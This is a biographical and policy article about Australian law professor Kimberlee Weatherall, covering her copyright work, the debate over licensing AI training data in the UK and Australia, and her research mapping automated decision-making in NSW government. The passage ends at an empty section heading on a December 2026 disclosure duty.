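# Kimberlee Weatherall: from intellectual property law to advising on AI regulation in Australia

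## Education, academic posts and public appointments

Kimberlee Weatherall is a professor of law at the University of Sydney who works on intellectual property and the regulation of data and artificial intelligence (AI). She first became known for her work on copyright, especially her criticism of the copyright terms Australia accepted in its 2004 free trade agreement with the United States. Her later research covers privacy, data and automated decision-making (ADM), in which computer systems make decisions about people or do a substantial part of the work of making them. In 2024 she sat on the AI Expert Group, a temporary panel that advised the Australian Government on rules for high-risk AI.

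Intellectual property (IP) is a family of legal rights over things people create or invent. In *Locked In*, a magazine article for general readers, Weatherall (2004) explained that these rights are meant to let creators keep some of the value of their creations by giving them the exclusive right to exploit them for a limited time. Patents cover inventions, while copyright covers works such as books, music, films and software and gives the owner control over copying.

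Weatherall spent her first years as an academic on copyright rules for digital technology. A computer cannot play or display a file without copying it, so rules on copying became rules on how software, disc players and networks may work. In *Kimberlee Weatherall*, the Australian Academy of the Humanities describes one line of research running from digitisation in the early 2000s through computer networks to machine learning. Her work on personal data also led her to AI. *Kimberlee Weatherall*, a profile from ADM+S, a multi-university research centre on automated decision-making, puts privacy law and the governance of data about people at the centre of her current work.

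### Training

In *Submission of Ms Kimberlee Weatherall*, which she sent to a Senate committee, Weatherall (2004) listed a combined arts and law degree with first-class honours in law from the University of Sydney, a Bachelor of Civil Law (BCL) from Oxford and a Master of Laws (LLM) from Yale. Despite its name, the BCL is a postgraduate course for people who already hold a law degree, at about the level of a master's.

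Before she taught, Weatherall practised law in Sydney at Mallesons Stephen Jaques, a large commercial firm. *Rate My Professor Kimberlee Weatherall*, a page on the careers site AcademicJobs, lists this job without giving years. AcademicJobs also dates her first two university posts, as lecturer at Melbourne from 2003 to 2006 and senior lecturer at Queensland from 2007 to 2011. A careers site is weaker evidence than a university record, but what she and others wrote at the time fits those dates.

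### Melbourne, the trade agreement and the blog

While a lecturer at the University of Melbourne, Weatherall was also Associate Director (Law) of the Intellectual Property Research Institute of Australia (IPRIA) there. The institute studied the law, economics and management of intellectual property. In her Senate submission of 30 April 2004, she gave both titles and mentioned several research projects then under way, particularly on how owners enforce their rights. She said she was writing in her own name and not for the institute.

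The trade agreement made Weatherall a public figure in the field. Its Chapter 17, on intellectual property, ran to 29 dense pages, and she wrote in the submission that if the chapter were the only question, she would strongly recommend rejecting it. She objected to some of the rules themselves. Her further objection, which would hold even for someone who liked the rules, was that Parliament cannot amend a treaty as it can a statute when technology changes, so it would lose the freedom to correct a mistake.

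In the magazine article, she also argued that stronger rights would raise costs for Australian users while much of the gain went overseas. Australia paid $1.82 billion in royalties and licence fees to the rest of the world in 2002–03 and received about $618 million. Michael Fraser, who ran the royalty-collecting body Copyright Agency Limited, had told senators that with strong protection Australia could become a net exporter of copyright works. Weatherall replied that creators also use other people's work as raw material, and stronger rights make that material more expensive. Her reply counters the assumption that more protection is always better, but it does not establish how large the two effects are. She accepted that there would be a case for strengthening the law if someone could show that a particular industry was suffering from weak protection and that the benefits of reform exceeded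 the costs.

She was making the same case online. *IP doomsday?*, posted on the Australian blog Club Troppo on 10 February 2004, discussed her complaint that negotiators had undone years of consultation. Her main example was the technical locks that copyright owners put on discs and files. Australian law banned the sale of devices for bypassing these locks but not the use of them, and the agreement seemed likely to ban use as well. EFF, the American digital rights group, also drew on her account of how the trade talks were overtaking Australia's copyright review.

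Her blog was called "Weatherall's Law", with the subtitle "IP in the land of Oz (and more)". The October 2005 posts in Weatherall (2005), *Weatherall's Law*, cover a European ruling on who may call cheese feta ("it's just silly"), the arrival of the iTunes store in Australia ("About bleedin' time") and, at length, *Stevens v Sony*. In that case, a dispute over PlayStation games, the High Court, Australia's highest court, considered how far the law on technical locks reached. Some of the people Weatherall knew were excited by a warning from one of the judges, Michael Kirby, that Parliament risked losing its constitutional power to make copyright laws if it pushed them beyond their traditional purposes.

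Weatherall did not think the warning would carry much weight. She pointed out that the High Court reads the copyright power broadly and had already accepted that it covers laws on circuit layouts and plant breeders' rights. Even if the power did not cover technical locks, Parliament could probably rely on its separate external affairs power, because an international copyright treaty deals with the subject. She therefore read Kirby's remarks as reasons for interpreting the statute narrowly. She also discussed a related argument by the law professor Brian Fitzgerald, that a broad ban might amount to taking property without fair compensation, and called it weak, adding "Maybe I'm wrong". She told her readers not to rely on these constitutional arguments, though they would have helped the cause she favoured. She took a simpler point from the case, that copyright can interfere with people's use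 of things they have bought, and wanted legislators to bear that in mind when drafting.

She stopped writing the blog in January 2007. In a farewell post, *Weatherall's Law*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2007) called the blog an "influential, must-read" source on Australian IP reform and reported that she would write less often, at another blog, LawFont. She had been cross-posting there since at least 2005.

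That year she also won the Rusty Wrench. Linux Australia's *Awards and Recognition* describes it as a prize for outstanding service to the free and open source software community in Australia and New Zealand, whose programmers publish code that anyone may use and change. Weatherall was the third winner, after the programmer Rusty Russell, for whom Linux Australia named the prize, and Pia Waugh. Her subject mattered to these programmers because they sometimes have to get round a technical lock to make one program work with another, a need she had raised in her Senate submission. Her 2005 blog posts also cite Russell's comments on the rights of people who buy copyright material. The prize is better evidence of her standing among people who wanted looser rules than of how copyright owners saw her.

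### Queensland, Sydney and the law reform bodies

Weatherall continued to work on trade policy after moving to the University of Queensland. Infojustice listed her at the university's TC Beirne School of Law when she analysed a leaked US draft for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade treaty among Pacific countries. *Kimberlee Weatherall*, a biography from the Australian telecommunications society TelSoc, confirms that she joined Sydney Law School in 2012, after Queensland, Melbourne and IPRIA. It also notes that she had been a member of the IP subcommittee of the Law Council of Australia, the national body for the legal profession, since 2006.

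She joined Sydney as an associate professor. AcademicJobs dates her promotion to professor to 2017, and ANU Press' *Kimberlee Weatherall*, a biography published with a book she co-edited that January, already gives her title as professor. The University of Sydney's *Kimberlee Weatherall* says she was also the law school's Associate Dean (Research), in or after 2017. It lists three grants from the Australian Research Council, the government's main funder of research outside medicine. Two involved industry partners, one for work on the idea of the consumer in trade mark law and the other on ebooks in public libraries. She held the third alone, for work on how treaties came to include rules on enforcing IP rights.

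During Weatherall's first years at Sydney, the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), a federal agency that examines areas of law and advises the government on changing them, conducted a large inquiry into copyright and the digital economy. The ALRC's *Participants* lists her as a member of the inquiry's advisory committee, alongside judges, librarians, barristers, staff of Google and Facebook, and the head of the Australian Copyright Council. According to the ALRC's *The inquiry process* (2013), the committee had 24 members and met three times, in July 2012, April 2013 and September 2013. Its members helped to identify issues and check the quality of the research and consultation. They sat as individuals, not as representatives, and did not write the recommendations.

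The Australian Law Reform Commission's final report, *Copyright and the digital economy* (2014), contained 30 recommendations. The main one was a "fair use" exception, a flexible rule that lets people use copyright works without permission where the use is fair. Weatherall had asked senators in 2004 to recommend that the government consider such an exception, so the commission ended up close to a position she had held for a decade. But the commission had also received 870 public submissions, and the commissioners alone were responsible for the result, which limits how much of it can be credited to her.

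In 2013, according to AcademicJobs, she took up a second appointment, on the Advisory Council on Intellectual Property. IP Australia's *ACIP IP review archive* describes it as an independent council with members from business, research, law and government. It reviewed parts of the IP system, advised the responsible minister, and advised on the running of IP Australia, the agency that grants patents and registers trade marks. The government dissolved the council in 2015, so her term ended no later than that year.

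Weatherall was on the board of the Australian Digital Alliance by January 2017, according to ANU Press. The Alliance is a coalition of libraries, universities, technology companies and others that campaigns for copyright law with more room for users, and it made a joint submission to the ALRC inquiry with a committee representing libraries. In 2004 she had endorsed its recommendations on how copyright law should treat internet providers. Unlike her two government appointments, the board seat put her on one side of a dispute over copyright. ANU Press also lists her as a former board member of the Arts Law Centre of Australia, which gives legal help to artists, so not all her outside work was on behalf of people who want to use others' creations.

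### AI ethics and the Centre for AI, Trust and Governance

Weatherall's next appointments were in AI ethics. By 2024 she was a fellow of the Gradient Institute, and she collaborates with its researchers. Platform.coop's *Kimberlee Weatherall* describes the institute as an independent data science research institute dedicated to developing ethical AI. The ADM+S profile, which is undated but mentions a class she gave in 2020, also lists her as a member of the Technical Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence Ethics of the Australian Computer Society, the professional association for people who work in information technology. By 2024 she was co-chair of what Cyber Conference's *Kimberlee Weatherall* calls the society's Advisory Committee on AI Ethics, which may be the same body under a new name.

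On 25 February 2025 the University of Sydney launched its Centre for AI, Trust and Governance, with Weatherall and Terry Flew, a professor of digital communication and culture, as co-directors. The centre belongs to the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences and draws in researchers from law, business, engineering and other disciplines. The University of Sydney's *Shaping an ethical AI future* (2025) sets out four aims:

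- to research the social, legal and ethical effects of AI, with scientists, lawyers and social scientists working together;
- to inform and influence government policy, so that Australia has best-practice AI regulation;
- to train doctoral students who have technical skills and also understand the social risks;
- to work with government, industry, civil society and other research institutions, including on new industry standards.

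Its first projects included one on how laws need to change for AI to serve the public interest and another on how the community can have more say over AI in schools and universities. Others dealt with trust in social institutions and with foreign actors who use AI to undermine democracy in the region. Work on the second aim began before the launch. The University of Sydney repository dates a submission by Weatherall and Flew to the British government's consultation on copyright and AI to 20 February, five days earlier.

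Weatherall is co-director of the centre, which has more than 60 researchers, according to the University of Sydney's *About us* page. The centre's funders include Google, IBM, a family foundation, a public relations firm and an investment company. Google and IBM both sell AI systems, so they have a stake in the regulation that the centre hopes to influence. The centre says it protects its independence through transparency and strict rules on conflicts of interest. Its list of funders does not show how much each contributed.

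## Copyright scholarship and the question of AI training

Weatherall wrote about two problems in intellectual property law long before language models made them urgent, and she has returned to them repeatedly. The people who create works often do not control the rights in them, and treaties leave a national parliament less room to change copyright law than voters might expect.

### Copyright from a blank page

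In 2017 Weatherall and Rebecca Giblin, a copyright scholar then at Monash University, edited *What if we could reimagine copyright?* They asked contributors to design a copyright law that would serve the public interest, as if there were no treaties, existing businesses or political obstacles to consider.

Copyright in a book begins when the author writes it and generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Authors usually sign their rights over to a publisher early, before anyone knows what the book will earn. In her chapter on duration, Giblin argued that this system is a poor way to pay for either investment or creativity. A publisher needs exclusive rights for long enough to recover its costs, which takes far less than a lifetime plus 70 years. The money from the remaining decades often goes to whoever bought the rights, though those decades are usually defended as a reward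 for authors. She proposed a much shorter first term, after which the rights would return to authors who claimed them and anyone could use the unclaimed works.

Another contributor, Dev Gangjee, considered bringing back registration, which would give users a record of whom to ask for permission. Weatherall's own chapter looked at enforcement from the position of a regulator trying to get people to comply, rather than an owner seeking a remedy.

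Many of the ideas in the editors' closing chapter, "A collection of impossible ideas", are legally impossible. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires its members to protect most works for at least 50 years after the author's death. It also forbids them to make foreign authors' rights depend on registration or any other formality. Proposing such ideas is still useful because it helps distinguish the rules a country keeps on their merits from those it keeps because a treaty requires them.

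### How treaties tie a parliament's hands

Weatherall used the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) as a case study in how governments come to make such promises. Australia, the United States, Japan, the European Union and several others negotiated it between 2008 and 2010, largely in secret and outside the international bodies that normally handle IP treaties. Despite its name, it covered copyright as well as counterfeit goods, with rules on damages, border seizures and criminal penalties. In "Politics, Compromise, Text and the Failures of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement", a 2011 article in the *Sydney Law Review*, she examined how bargaining had changed the text. She judged the agreement a failure even though compromise had softened many of the toughest proposals.

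Weatherall objected in 2004 that Parliament cannot amend a treaty as it can a statute. This mostly matters when Parliament wants to reduce protection, because agreements like this set a minimum for owners' rights and remedies and mostly leave exceptions for users optional. Parliament can add protection by itself, but going below the minimum breaches the agreement, and under many trade agreements a breach can bring retaliation. In the 2004 agreement with the United States, for example, Australia promised to lengthen copyright by 20 years, and it cannot now reverse that extension on its own, whatever a later inquiry concludes. ACTA never took effect. The European Parliament rejected it in 2012 and too few countries ratified it, so it is better evidence of how governments write these rules than of any harm the rules did in Australia.

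Weatherall has also written about trade mark law, where courts often decide disputes by asking whether an ordinary consumer would confuse two brands. In "The Consumer as the Empirical Measure of Trade Mark Law" (*Modern Law Review*, 2017), she considered how far that consumer is a real person whose behaviour researchers could measure, and how far a legal construct. If the consumer is largely a construct, better surveys of shoppers will help courts decide fewer cases than one might hope.

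### Who owns an academic article?

Her article *Managing ownership of copyright in research publications* examines who owns the research that Australian universities produce, which its abstract calls a "surprisingly complex question". Under Australian law the author normally owns a new work, but an employer owns what an employee writes as part of the job. Academics are employees, and universities expect them to publish. Yet they choose their own topics and publishers, and many universities have policies that leave scholarly writing with staff. It is debatable whether a given article falls under the employer's rule, and whether a general policy can move ownership, since a transfer of copyright needs a signed document. Students are usually not employees, so the rule usually does not cover their work. The person who signs a publisher's contract may therefore not own the copyright.

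A university that does not know who owns a research paper cannot safely put it online for everyone to read, and neither can an author who has already signed the rights away. The article aims to help universities, researchers and support staff make better use of limited research money and manage the competing pressures to publish and to have an impact. It advises managing ownership for the public benefit instead of letting the last form to arrive decide it.

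### Why training a model involves copying

Training an AI model raises the same ownership questions for millions of works at once. To build a language model, a developer collects text, often with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages. Each download puts a copy on the developer's computers. The developer then filters the collection, removes duplicates and converts the text into numbers, usually making more copies. During training, the computers load the text in small batches, the model predicts the next word or fragment, and software adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error. The finished model contains those settings rather than the collected texts, although models sometimes memorise passages and can reproduce them.

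Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, points out that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so a developer can extract the patterns in songs or books without reproducing them word for word. This is a serious answer to complaints about what a model produces, but a weaker one to complaints about training, because the developer has copied whole works before the model learns anything from them.

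A text and data mining exception would let developers make those copies without permission. Text and data mining, which predates generative AI, is the use of computers to find patterns in large collections. Medical researchers, for example, use it to search thousands of papers for links that no one could find by reading. Whether an exception also covers a company training a commercial model depends on how a parliament drafts it. Singapore's express exception does, as Morrow notes, while in the United States training is lawful if it meets the fair use standard. An exception for training would not normally cover output that reproduces a protected novel.

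### The British opt-out proposal

The British government put a compromise to the public in the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024). It favoured a copyright exception that would allow data mining unless the owner had reserved the rights, or opted out. Developers ordinarily need the owner's permission first.

An owner therefore needs a machine-readable way to refuse. The most widely used method is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the crawlers that should stay away. According to the British law firm TLT, the consultation paper acknowledged that owners faced several competing systems and that nothing required AI firms to recognise any of them. Robots.txt also applies to locations on the web rather than to works, so a photographer who blocks crawlers from a personal website has no control over the copies on a newspaper's site.

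In their February 2025 *Submission to the UK Copyright and AI Consultation*, Weatherall and Flew welcomed the government's recognition that developers train models across borders and that there is a tension between creators' rights and new technology. Their first concern was that creators often do not hold the rights to their work. A record company may be glad to sell its catalogue for training while the singers on it are not, and a law that gives "rights holders" control may give singers nothing. They proposed that academic authors be able to retain rights in their work, and that creators have their own representatives when others negotiate licences.

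Weatherall and Flew also doubted that opt-outs would work where a work has several owners, or where an online intermediary stands between the owner and the crawler. Suppose, for example, that a journal article has three authors. The first works at an Australian university that leaves copyright with its staff, the second works at one that claims it, and the third is a doctoral student. The first author signs the publisher's form for everyone. If the form transfers the copyright, and the first author had authority to sign for the others, the publisher can opt out or sell the article to an AI developer, whatever the authors prefer.

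If the form only gives the publisher a licence, the copyright stays with the first author, the second author's university and the student. Co-owners in Australia generally need each other's consent to license a work, but that rule does not settle whether one of them could opt out alone, which a new law would have to specify.

Even if the student were allowed to refuse, the student would still have to get the refusal to the crawler. The published version is on the publisher's website, the accepted manuscript is in a university repository, and an early draft may be somewhere else. None of the authors controls the robots.txt file on any of these sites. If the publisher blocks AI crawlers and the university does not, the developer still gets the article from the repository.

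For this reason Weatherall and Flew asked the government to consider collective licensing. A collecting society manages rights for many owners. It can license all their works for one fee and divide the money among them, so the developer no longer has to find the student. But the society has to decide how much each work is worth and whether to pay the author or the publisher. This raises Weatherall and Flew's first concern again, which is why they wanted creators in the negotiations.

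Lastly, they supported requiring developers to disclose what they train on, but they wanted rights holders to be open as well. A developer willing to pay for the journal article cannot do so unless someone states who owns it. They also warned of legal risks, including exposure to copyright lawsuits in other countries. A published list of training material is useful evidence for an owner who wants to sue somewhere with stricter law.

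The British government received more than 11,500 submissions. The vast majority rejected the exception and favoured licensing, and the government later stopped pursuing it, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford IP researchers cited in UK government report on copyright*. Not all critics of the opt-out wanted stronger control for owners. *Copyright and AI in the UK* (2025), a journal article, called the proposal a missed opportunity to adopt a simpler innovation policy that avoided the problems of rights reservation.

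### Australia refuses an exception

While the British government was still deciding, the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent adviser on economic policy, sought views on extending fair dealing to text and data mining in its interim report of August 2025. Fair dealing is a set of exceptions for listed purposes, such as research, criticism and news reporting, and the use must also be fair. The new exception would therefore not be a "blank cheque" for every work and every model, according to a passage quoted in *Creators first?* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Mallesons. The Commission also described collective licensing as a workable route to paid access. In 2016 it had expected copyright reform to help medical and scientific researchers with data mining, and the Australian Law Reform Commission had also discussed data mining when it recommended fair use.

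Creative workers objected that their work would subsidise some of the richest companies in the world. Musicians told a Senate committee in October 2025 that developers should pay properly for what they use. According to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026), one musician said that even an opt-out would leave individual artists facing "global, billion-dollar companies". The fairness test in the Commission's version partly addresses these objections, but an artist would have to go to court to rely on it, and few can afford to.

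Weatherall, Flew, Francesco Bailo, Kalervo Gulson, José-Miguel Bello-Villarino and Daniel Gozman responded to the Commission in a submission that the Centre for AI, Trust and Governance dates to 21 October 2025. In their abstract they criticised the Commission's framing of the problem, arguing that data, technology and skills are not merely technical or economic matters and that policy has to take account of wider social, cultural and institutional change. They took no position there on the copyright exception, so the British submission is the better guide to Weatherall's views on training.

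Five days later, on 26 October, the government rejected a copyright exception for AI training. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said that an exception would let developers use Australian works for free and without permission. She asked a reference group of creative and technology interests to work on paid licensing, the copyright status of material made with AI, and a cheaper forum for small claims.

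### From refusal to licensing, 2026

Ruling out the exception left open how developers would get permission. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* lists the three main models under consideration in mid-2026. Under voluntary licensing, owners and developers make their own deals. Under collective licensing, they deal through collecting societies. Under statutory licensing, Parliament gives the permission and developers pay a fee. Australian schools and universities already copy books under a statutory licence.

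In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). This was a promise, though Morrow wrote later that month as if it were already law. It looked less firm after 15 September, when David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled confidential consultation documents that set out two options, which Information Age described. Under the first, a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owners had not digitally protected. Under the second, known as extended collective licensing, developers would sign with collecting societies and similar bodies, whose licences would also cover creators in the same industry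 who had never joined. Both options included an opt-out.

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called this a mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". She had a point about the default, since creators who did nothing would be included. But unlike under a mining exception, developers would have to pay someone first.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies say that they cannot negotiate with every creator individually. The government expects AI to bring up to $150 billion of data centre investment over ten years, but copyright law is national, so developers can train elsewhere. OpenAI has said it is not ready to discuss training in Australia until the copyright question is resolved. Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, replied that supermarkets routinely deal with far more suppliers than AI companies would need to, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former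 ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). He also warned that foreign owners might challenge the reforms as a taking of property without "just terms". Weatherall called a similar constitutional argument weak in 2005, but that argument was about a ban on bypassing technical locks, which takes much less from anyone than a licence over their work would.

Treaties have also come back into the argument, this time in support of copyright owners. In a letter of 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) told Albanese that the proposals would breach Australia's international obligations and destroy the market for voluntary licences. Berne gives the first claim some force, because a rule that authors must act to keep their rights looks rather like the kind of formality it prohibits. The second claim is a prediction that depends on what developers would have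 to pay. The coalition's members range from individual creators to large businesses, whose interests differ, according to Weatherall and Flew. In an earlier letter, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other owners' groups argued that European experience shows opt-outs do not work in practice, which is close to what Weatherall and Flew had feared.

As of early December 2026, Parliament has passed no new law on AI training. A developer that copies protected works in Australia to train a commercial model still needs permission unless an existing exception applies, and none was written for AI training. The government is consulting and expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027. On 20 November, Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Meta and Google. Four days later, a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer"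 for creators to receive payment, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. Bansal (2026) notes in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the class action and a payment scheme fit poorly together, because the scheme would let developers train once they pay, while the claimants would argue that developers needed consent. The committee did not say how a payment scheme would work, so it is still unclear how the money would be split between authors and their publishers.

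## Research on automated decisions in government and business

Weatherall's research on automated decision-making draws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection law, and on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. It draws on these areas because copyright gives people no say over most of the data that organisations hold about them. For example, a lender that scores someone's repayment history does not copy any work that person created.

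She does much of this research at ADM+S, which the Australian Research Council funds. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts the centre, and other universities run local groups called nodes. According to *Examining the boundaries of law and technology* (2020), a University of Sydney interview with Weatherall soon after she became a chief investigator, the centre brings together researchers from law, data science, and media and communications, with partners in government and industry. By 2024 she was also leading the Sydney node, according to the NSW Parliament's *Hearing Schedule* (2024). She also works on AI ethics and data governance with the Humanising Machine Intelligence group at the Australian National University, according to her ADM+S profile.

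### From prediction to decision

In the 2020 interview, Weatherall said a company might use the way someone handles a touchscreen to predict a health condition, or use social network data to predict whether they will repay a loan or keep a job. The prediction then influences whether that person gets insurance, credit, work or a place on a training course, often with little human involvement. Her examples of how this goes wrong included systems that rate people of colour as more likely to reoffend and systems that show men and women different job advertisements.

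She also objected that firms and governments have "all the power, and all the data", and she expected privacy, discrimination and consumer law to change to correct the imbalance. Her description of the imbalance is slightly overstated, since people can already complain and sue, but someone who does not know that a computer scored them has no reason to do either.

At the time she was working with Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law, and data scientists at the Gradient Institute on how to turn legal ideas such as fairness into requirements for a system. This is hard because software needs a rule it can test, while the law often sets a standard that someone has to judge. Australian discrimination law, for example, can prohibit a condition that disadvantages women if it is unreasonable. An engineer can remove sex from a lending model and measure whether women still get fewer loans, as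 they may if the model penalises career breaks. But the engineer can't calculate whether the remaining gap is reasonable, because that depends on why the lender needs the condition and what else it could have done.

Even the measurement involves a choice, such as whether to aim for equal approval rates or for equal error rates among people who would have repaid. If the two groups repay at different rates, a model generally cannot achieve both without making other errors more common in one group. Someone has to decide which matters more, and a programmer has no special authority to do so.

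A simpler case is online birth registration in New South Wales (NSW), Australia's most populous state. The system registers a birth automatically when the parents' details match the hospital's. State law prohibits obscene or offensive names, but a journalist found that the system would accept "Methamphetamine Rules". Matching two records is easy to program, but screening names is harder. A clerk would have noticed this one immediately, whereas a list of banned words would catch only some bad names because parents can always think of new ones.

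### Robodebt and the garnishee orders

Robodebt, a Commonwealth scheme that claimed debts from people who had received welfare payments, is a recurring example in Australian debates on automated decisions. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income would be treated as having earned $1,000 every fortnight. This produced a debt that they did not owe, and they had to prove it wrong. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million of it. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that officials had introduced the scheme despite advice questioning whether it was legal.

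The calculation needed only division, not AI. New South Wales had a similar case, which *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) describes as part of the background to its own study. A garnishee order takes money for a debt directly from a person's bank account, sometimes leaving too little for rent. Revenue NSW, the state's revenue office, issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and, after automating the process, more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The state Ombudsman, an independent official who oversees how agencies treat the public, obtained legal advice that the system had operated unlawfully from early 2016 to March 2019 because no authorised person had considered whether to issue each order. The agency later added a human step, but it remained doubtful whether that was enough.

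### The New South Wales study

The Ombudsman published that case in 2021, in a report on how administrative law applies to automated decisions. Nobody knew how many other systems there were, and agencies had no specific duty to report them. The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) explains that people need to know about a system before they can properly use their rights to have a decision reviewed, and that oversight bodies need to know about it before they can check it. The Ombudsman therefore commissioned a study from eight ADM+S researchers, with Weatherall as first author, and believed it to be the first of its kind in any Australian jurisdiction.

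The researchers included systems that make a final decision, recommend one, guide an official through it or gather facts for it, whether or not the systems use AI. They left out clinical decisions and purely internal business processes. In 2023 they asked state departments, agencies and local councils to list every system they were using, had stopped using in the past three years or planned to use in the next three.

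| | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 206 | 128 |
| Replied | 77 (37%) | 35 (27%) |
| Using or planning ADM | 46 | 14 |
| Systems reported | 136 | 77 |
| Systems in use | 89 | 53 |
| Systems in a pilot, in development or planned | 45 | 23 |

About a third of the systems were not yet in use, which the researchers took as a sign that automation was speeding up. But they cautioned that survey respondents think first of new projects, and that some planned systems will replace old ones. Among councils, automation was mostly urban. Five of the six metropolitan councils that replied had 46 systems between them, while the three rural councils had none.

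State bodies classified the technology in 99 of their systems. The most common type, used in 45, was the structured decision-making tool, which takes an official through a fixed series of steps. About two dozen were fully automated systems that applied set rules, and 18 assessed risk, made predictions or sorted people into profiles. Councils relied more on full automation, mainly for simple and repetitive tasks. The researchers concluded that people in state government mostly still make the final decision, but warned that an official who always accepts the computer's recommendation has in effect handed the decision over.

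Weatherall and colleagues give examples in a shorter executive report. One regional council uses an online tool to tell residents whether they need a permit to prune a tree. The state transport agency uses cameras to detect road rule breaches, and an officer reviews each one before issuing a penalty. The prison service classifies inmates with a partly automated decision tree and planned to add predictions. Another organisation planned to explore a tool for predicting whether a child's placement in out-of-home care would last.

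The team also searched official websites, annual reports and procurement records for terms such as "algorithm" and "machine learning". They found 977 possible systems and rated 530 as highly relevant. Only 12% to 18% of the systems in the survey matched anything on this list. Some of the gap arises because websites describe old pilots and vague ambitions, and agencies often call a system "digital" or "online" instead of automated. Even so, a resident searching for these systems would probably have missed most of those that officials had reported.

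The researchers picked 54 systems for a longer survey on how organisations run them, and received answers on 26. The most common aim was to reduce administrative error, reported for 19 systems, followed by managing data and raising productivity. Organisations had involved a lawyer at the design stage for fewer than half of the systems. One council reported no explicit authorisation or guidance for its number-plate reading system. The results do not describe the whole public sector, because the team chose the 54 systems for their legal interest. The lack of legal input is still worrying, given that Robodebt and the garnishee orders were both unlawful.

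Officials also described practical limits in interviews. Several councils wanted cameras to monitor street parking. Reading a number plate is easy, but the cameras had difficulty with plates on parallel-parked cars, telling a parked car from a stopped car with people inside, and disability permits hanging from mirrors. In the cases the researchers discussed, the councils ended their trials.

The study's main weakness was that participation was voluntary. Nobody independently checked the answers of the agencies that replied. Some officials worried about security or unwanted scrutiny. Others disputed that their system counted as automated decision-making, because a person made the final decision. There was also no standard unit to count. A large transport system with many automated functions might be one entry, while a small agency listed each function separately. For this reason Weatherall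 and colleagues call their work a mapping rather than a count.

After the researchers had finished their survey, the Ombudsman wrote to every department, and this time all of them replied. The state total rose from 136 systems to 198, and the overall total from 213 to 275. The survey had therefore missed nearly a third of the state systems that departments were willing to list when their watchdog asked. The Ombudsman did not repeat the exercise with councils, most of which had never answered.

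Both the researchers and the NSW Ombudsman concluded that voluntary reporting would not give the public a complete picture. The researchers set out the case for a public register, which would give auditors a starting point and let agencies learn from each other. They suggested deciding which systems to list by their role and their effect on people, not by whether they use AI. They also suggested asking for more detail about systems that make or enforce decisions than about those that only collect data.

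### Evidence to the state parliament

The Ombudsman sent the study to Parliament on 8 March 2024. On the same day Weatherall and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, another of its authors, gave evidence in Sydney at the first hearing of the state parliament's inquiry into AI. Nickels (2024), in *ADM+S research informs NSW Artificial Intelligence Inquiry*, lists their five main findings:

- government use of ADM was widespread and growing;
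- agencies were interested in AI, but simpler automation and data matching were widespread;
- sensors and image analysis were common, including in councils;
- people were mostly still involved in decisions, though further automation was "a short step away";
- developers of these systems might need wider expertise and more testing.

The committee went on to recommend a permanent register of ADM systems, according to iTnews' *NSW gov asked to employ multiple 'chief AI officers'*. The government agreed to look at making high-risk uses more visible but did not accept a public register of every system. It argued that the systems were too common and that there were no "universally accepted definitions", according to InnovationAus' *NSW Government to Explore Central AI Office* (2024). Weatherall's team had run into the same problem with definitions but saw it as one reason to build a register, because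 doing so would make agencies agree on terms.

A federal Senate committee also used the study, describing its findings in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* as likely to apply broadly to all Australian governments. That is plausible, since other governments do similar work with similar software, but the study covered only one state and most of the organisations approached did not reply.

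### Standards and assurance

A register would show that a system exists, but not that it works lawfully. The follow-up survey found little sign of external audits or independent legal reviews. Assurance means checking a system and documenting the result, and technical standards provide criteria for the check. Weatherall's working paper *What role for standards and assurance in regulating artificial intelligence in Australia?* considers whether a European approach based on standards would be desirable in Australia, according to APO, an online library of policy research. APO also lists the paper among the work of Fiona Haines, a scholar of regulation.

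The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the software's risks, use suitable training data and design the software so that people can oversee it. The Act leaves much of the detail, such as which tests to run and what to record, to European standards bodies. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, the law presumes that it has met the duties the standard covers. Such a company can check its own compliance for most kinds of high-risk system, but some need an outside assessor.

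Standards appeal to Australia mostly for practical reasons. Australia is a small market that buys much of its software from abroad, and suppliers could meet one set of requirements instead of two. Standards also give engineers more specific guidance than a duty to be fair, and experts can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

The main objection is that standards bodies would settle questions that are not technical. A standard can specify how to measure the gap between men's and women's loan approvals, but somebody still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Companies may have more influence over that decision because, unlike most community groups, they can afford to send staff to years of committee meetings. Europe also has a charter of fundamental rights to support its standards, while Australia has no national human rights act. Australia would have little say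 over rules written in Europe. Weatherall made a similar complaint about trade treaties in 2004, although a parliament can drop a standard far more easily than leave a treaty. Standards therefore seem more useful for testing whether a camera reads number plates correctly than for deciding whether a council should use one.

### The duty to disclose from December 2026

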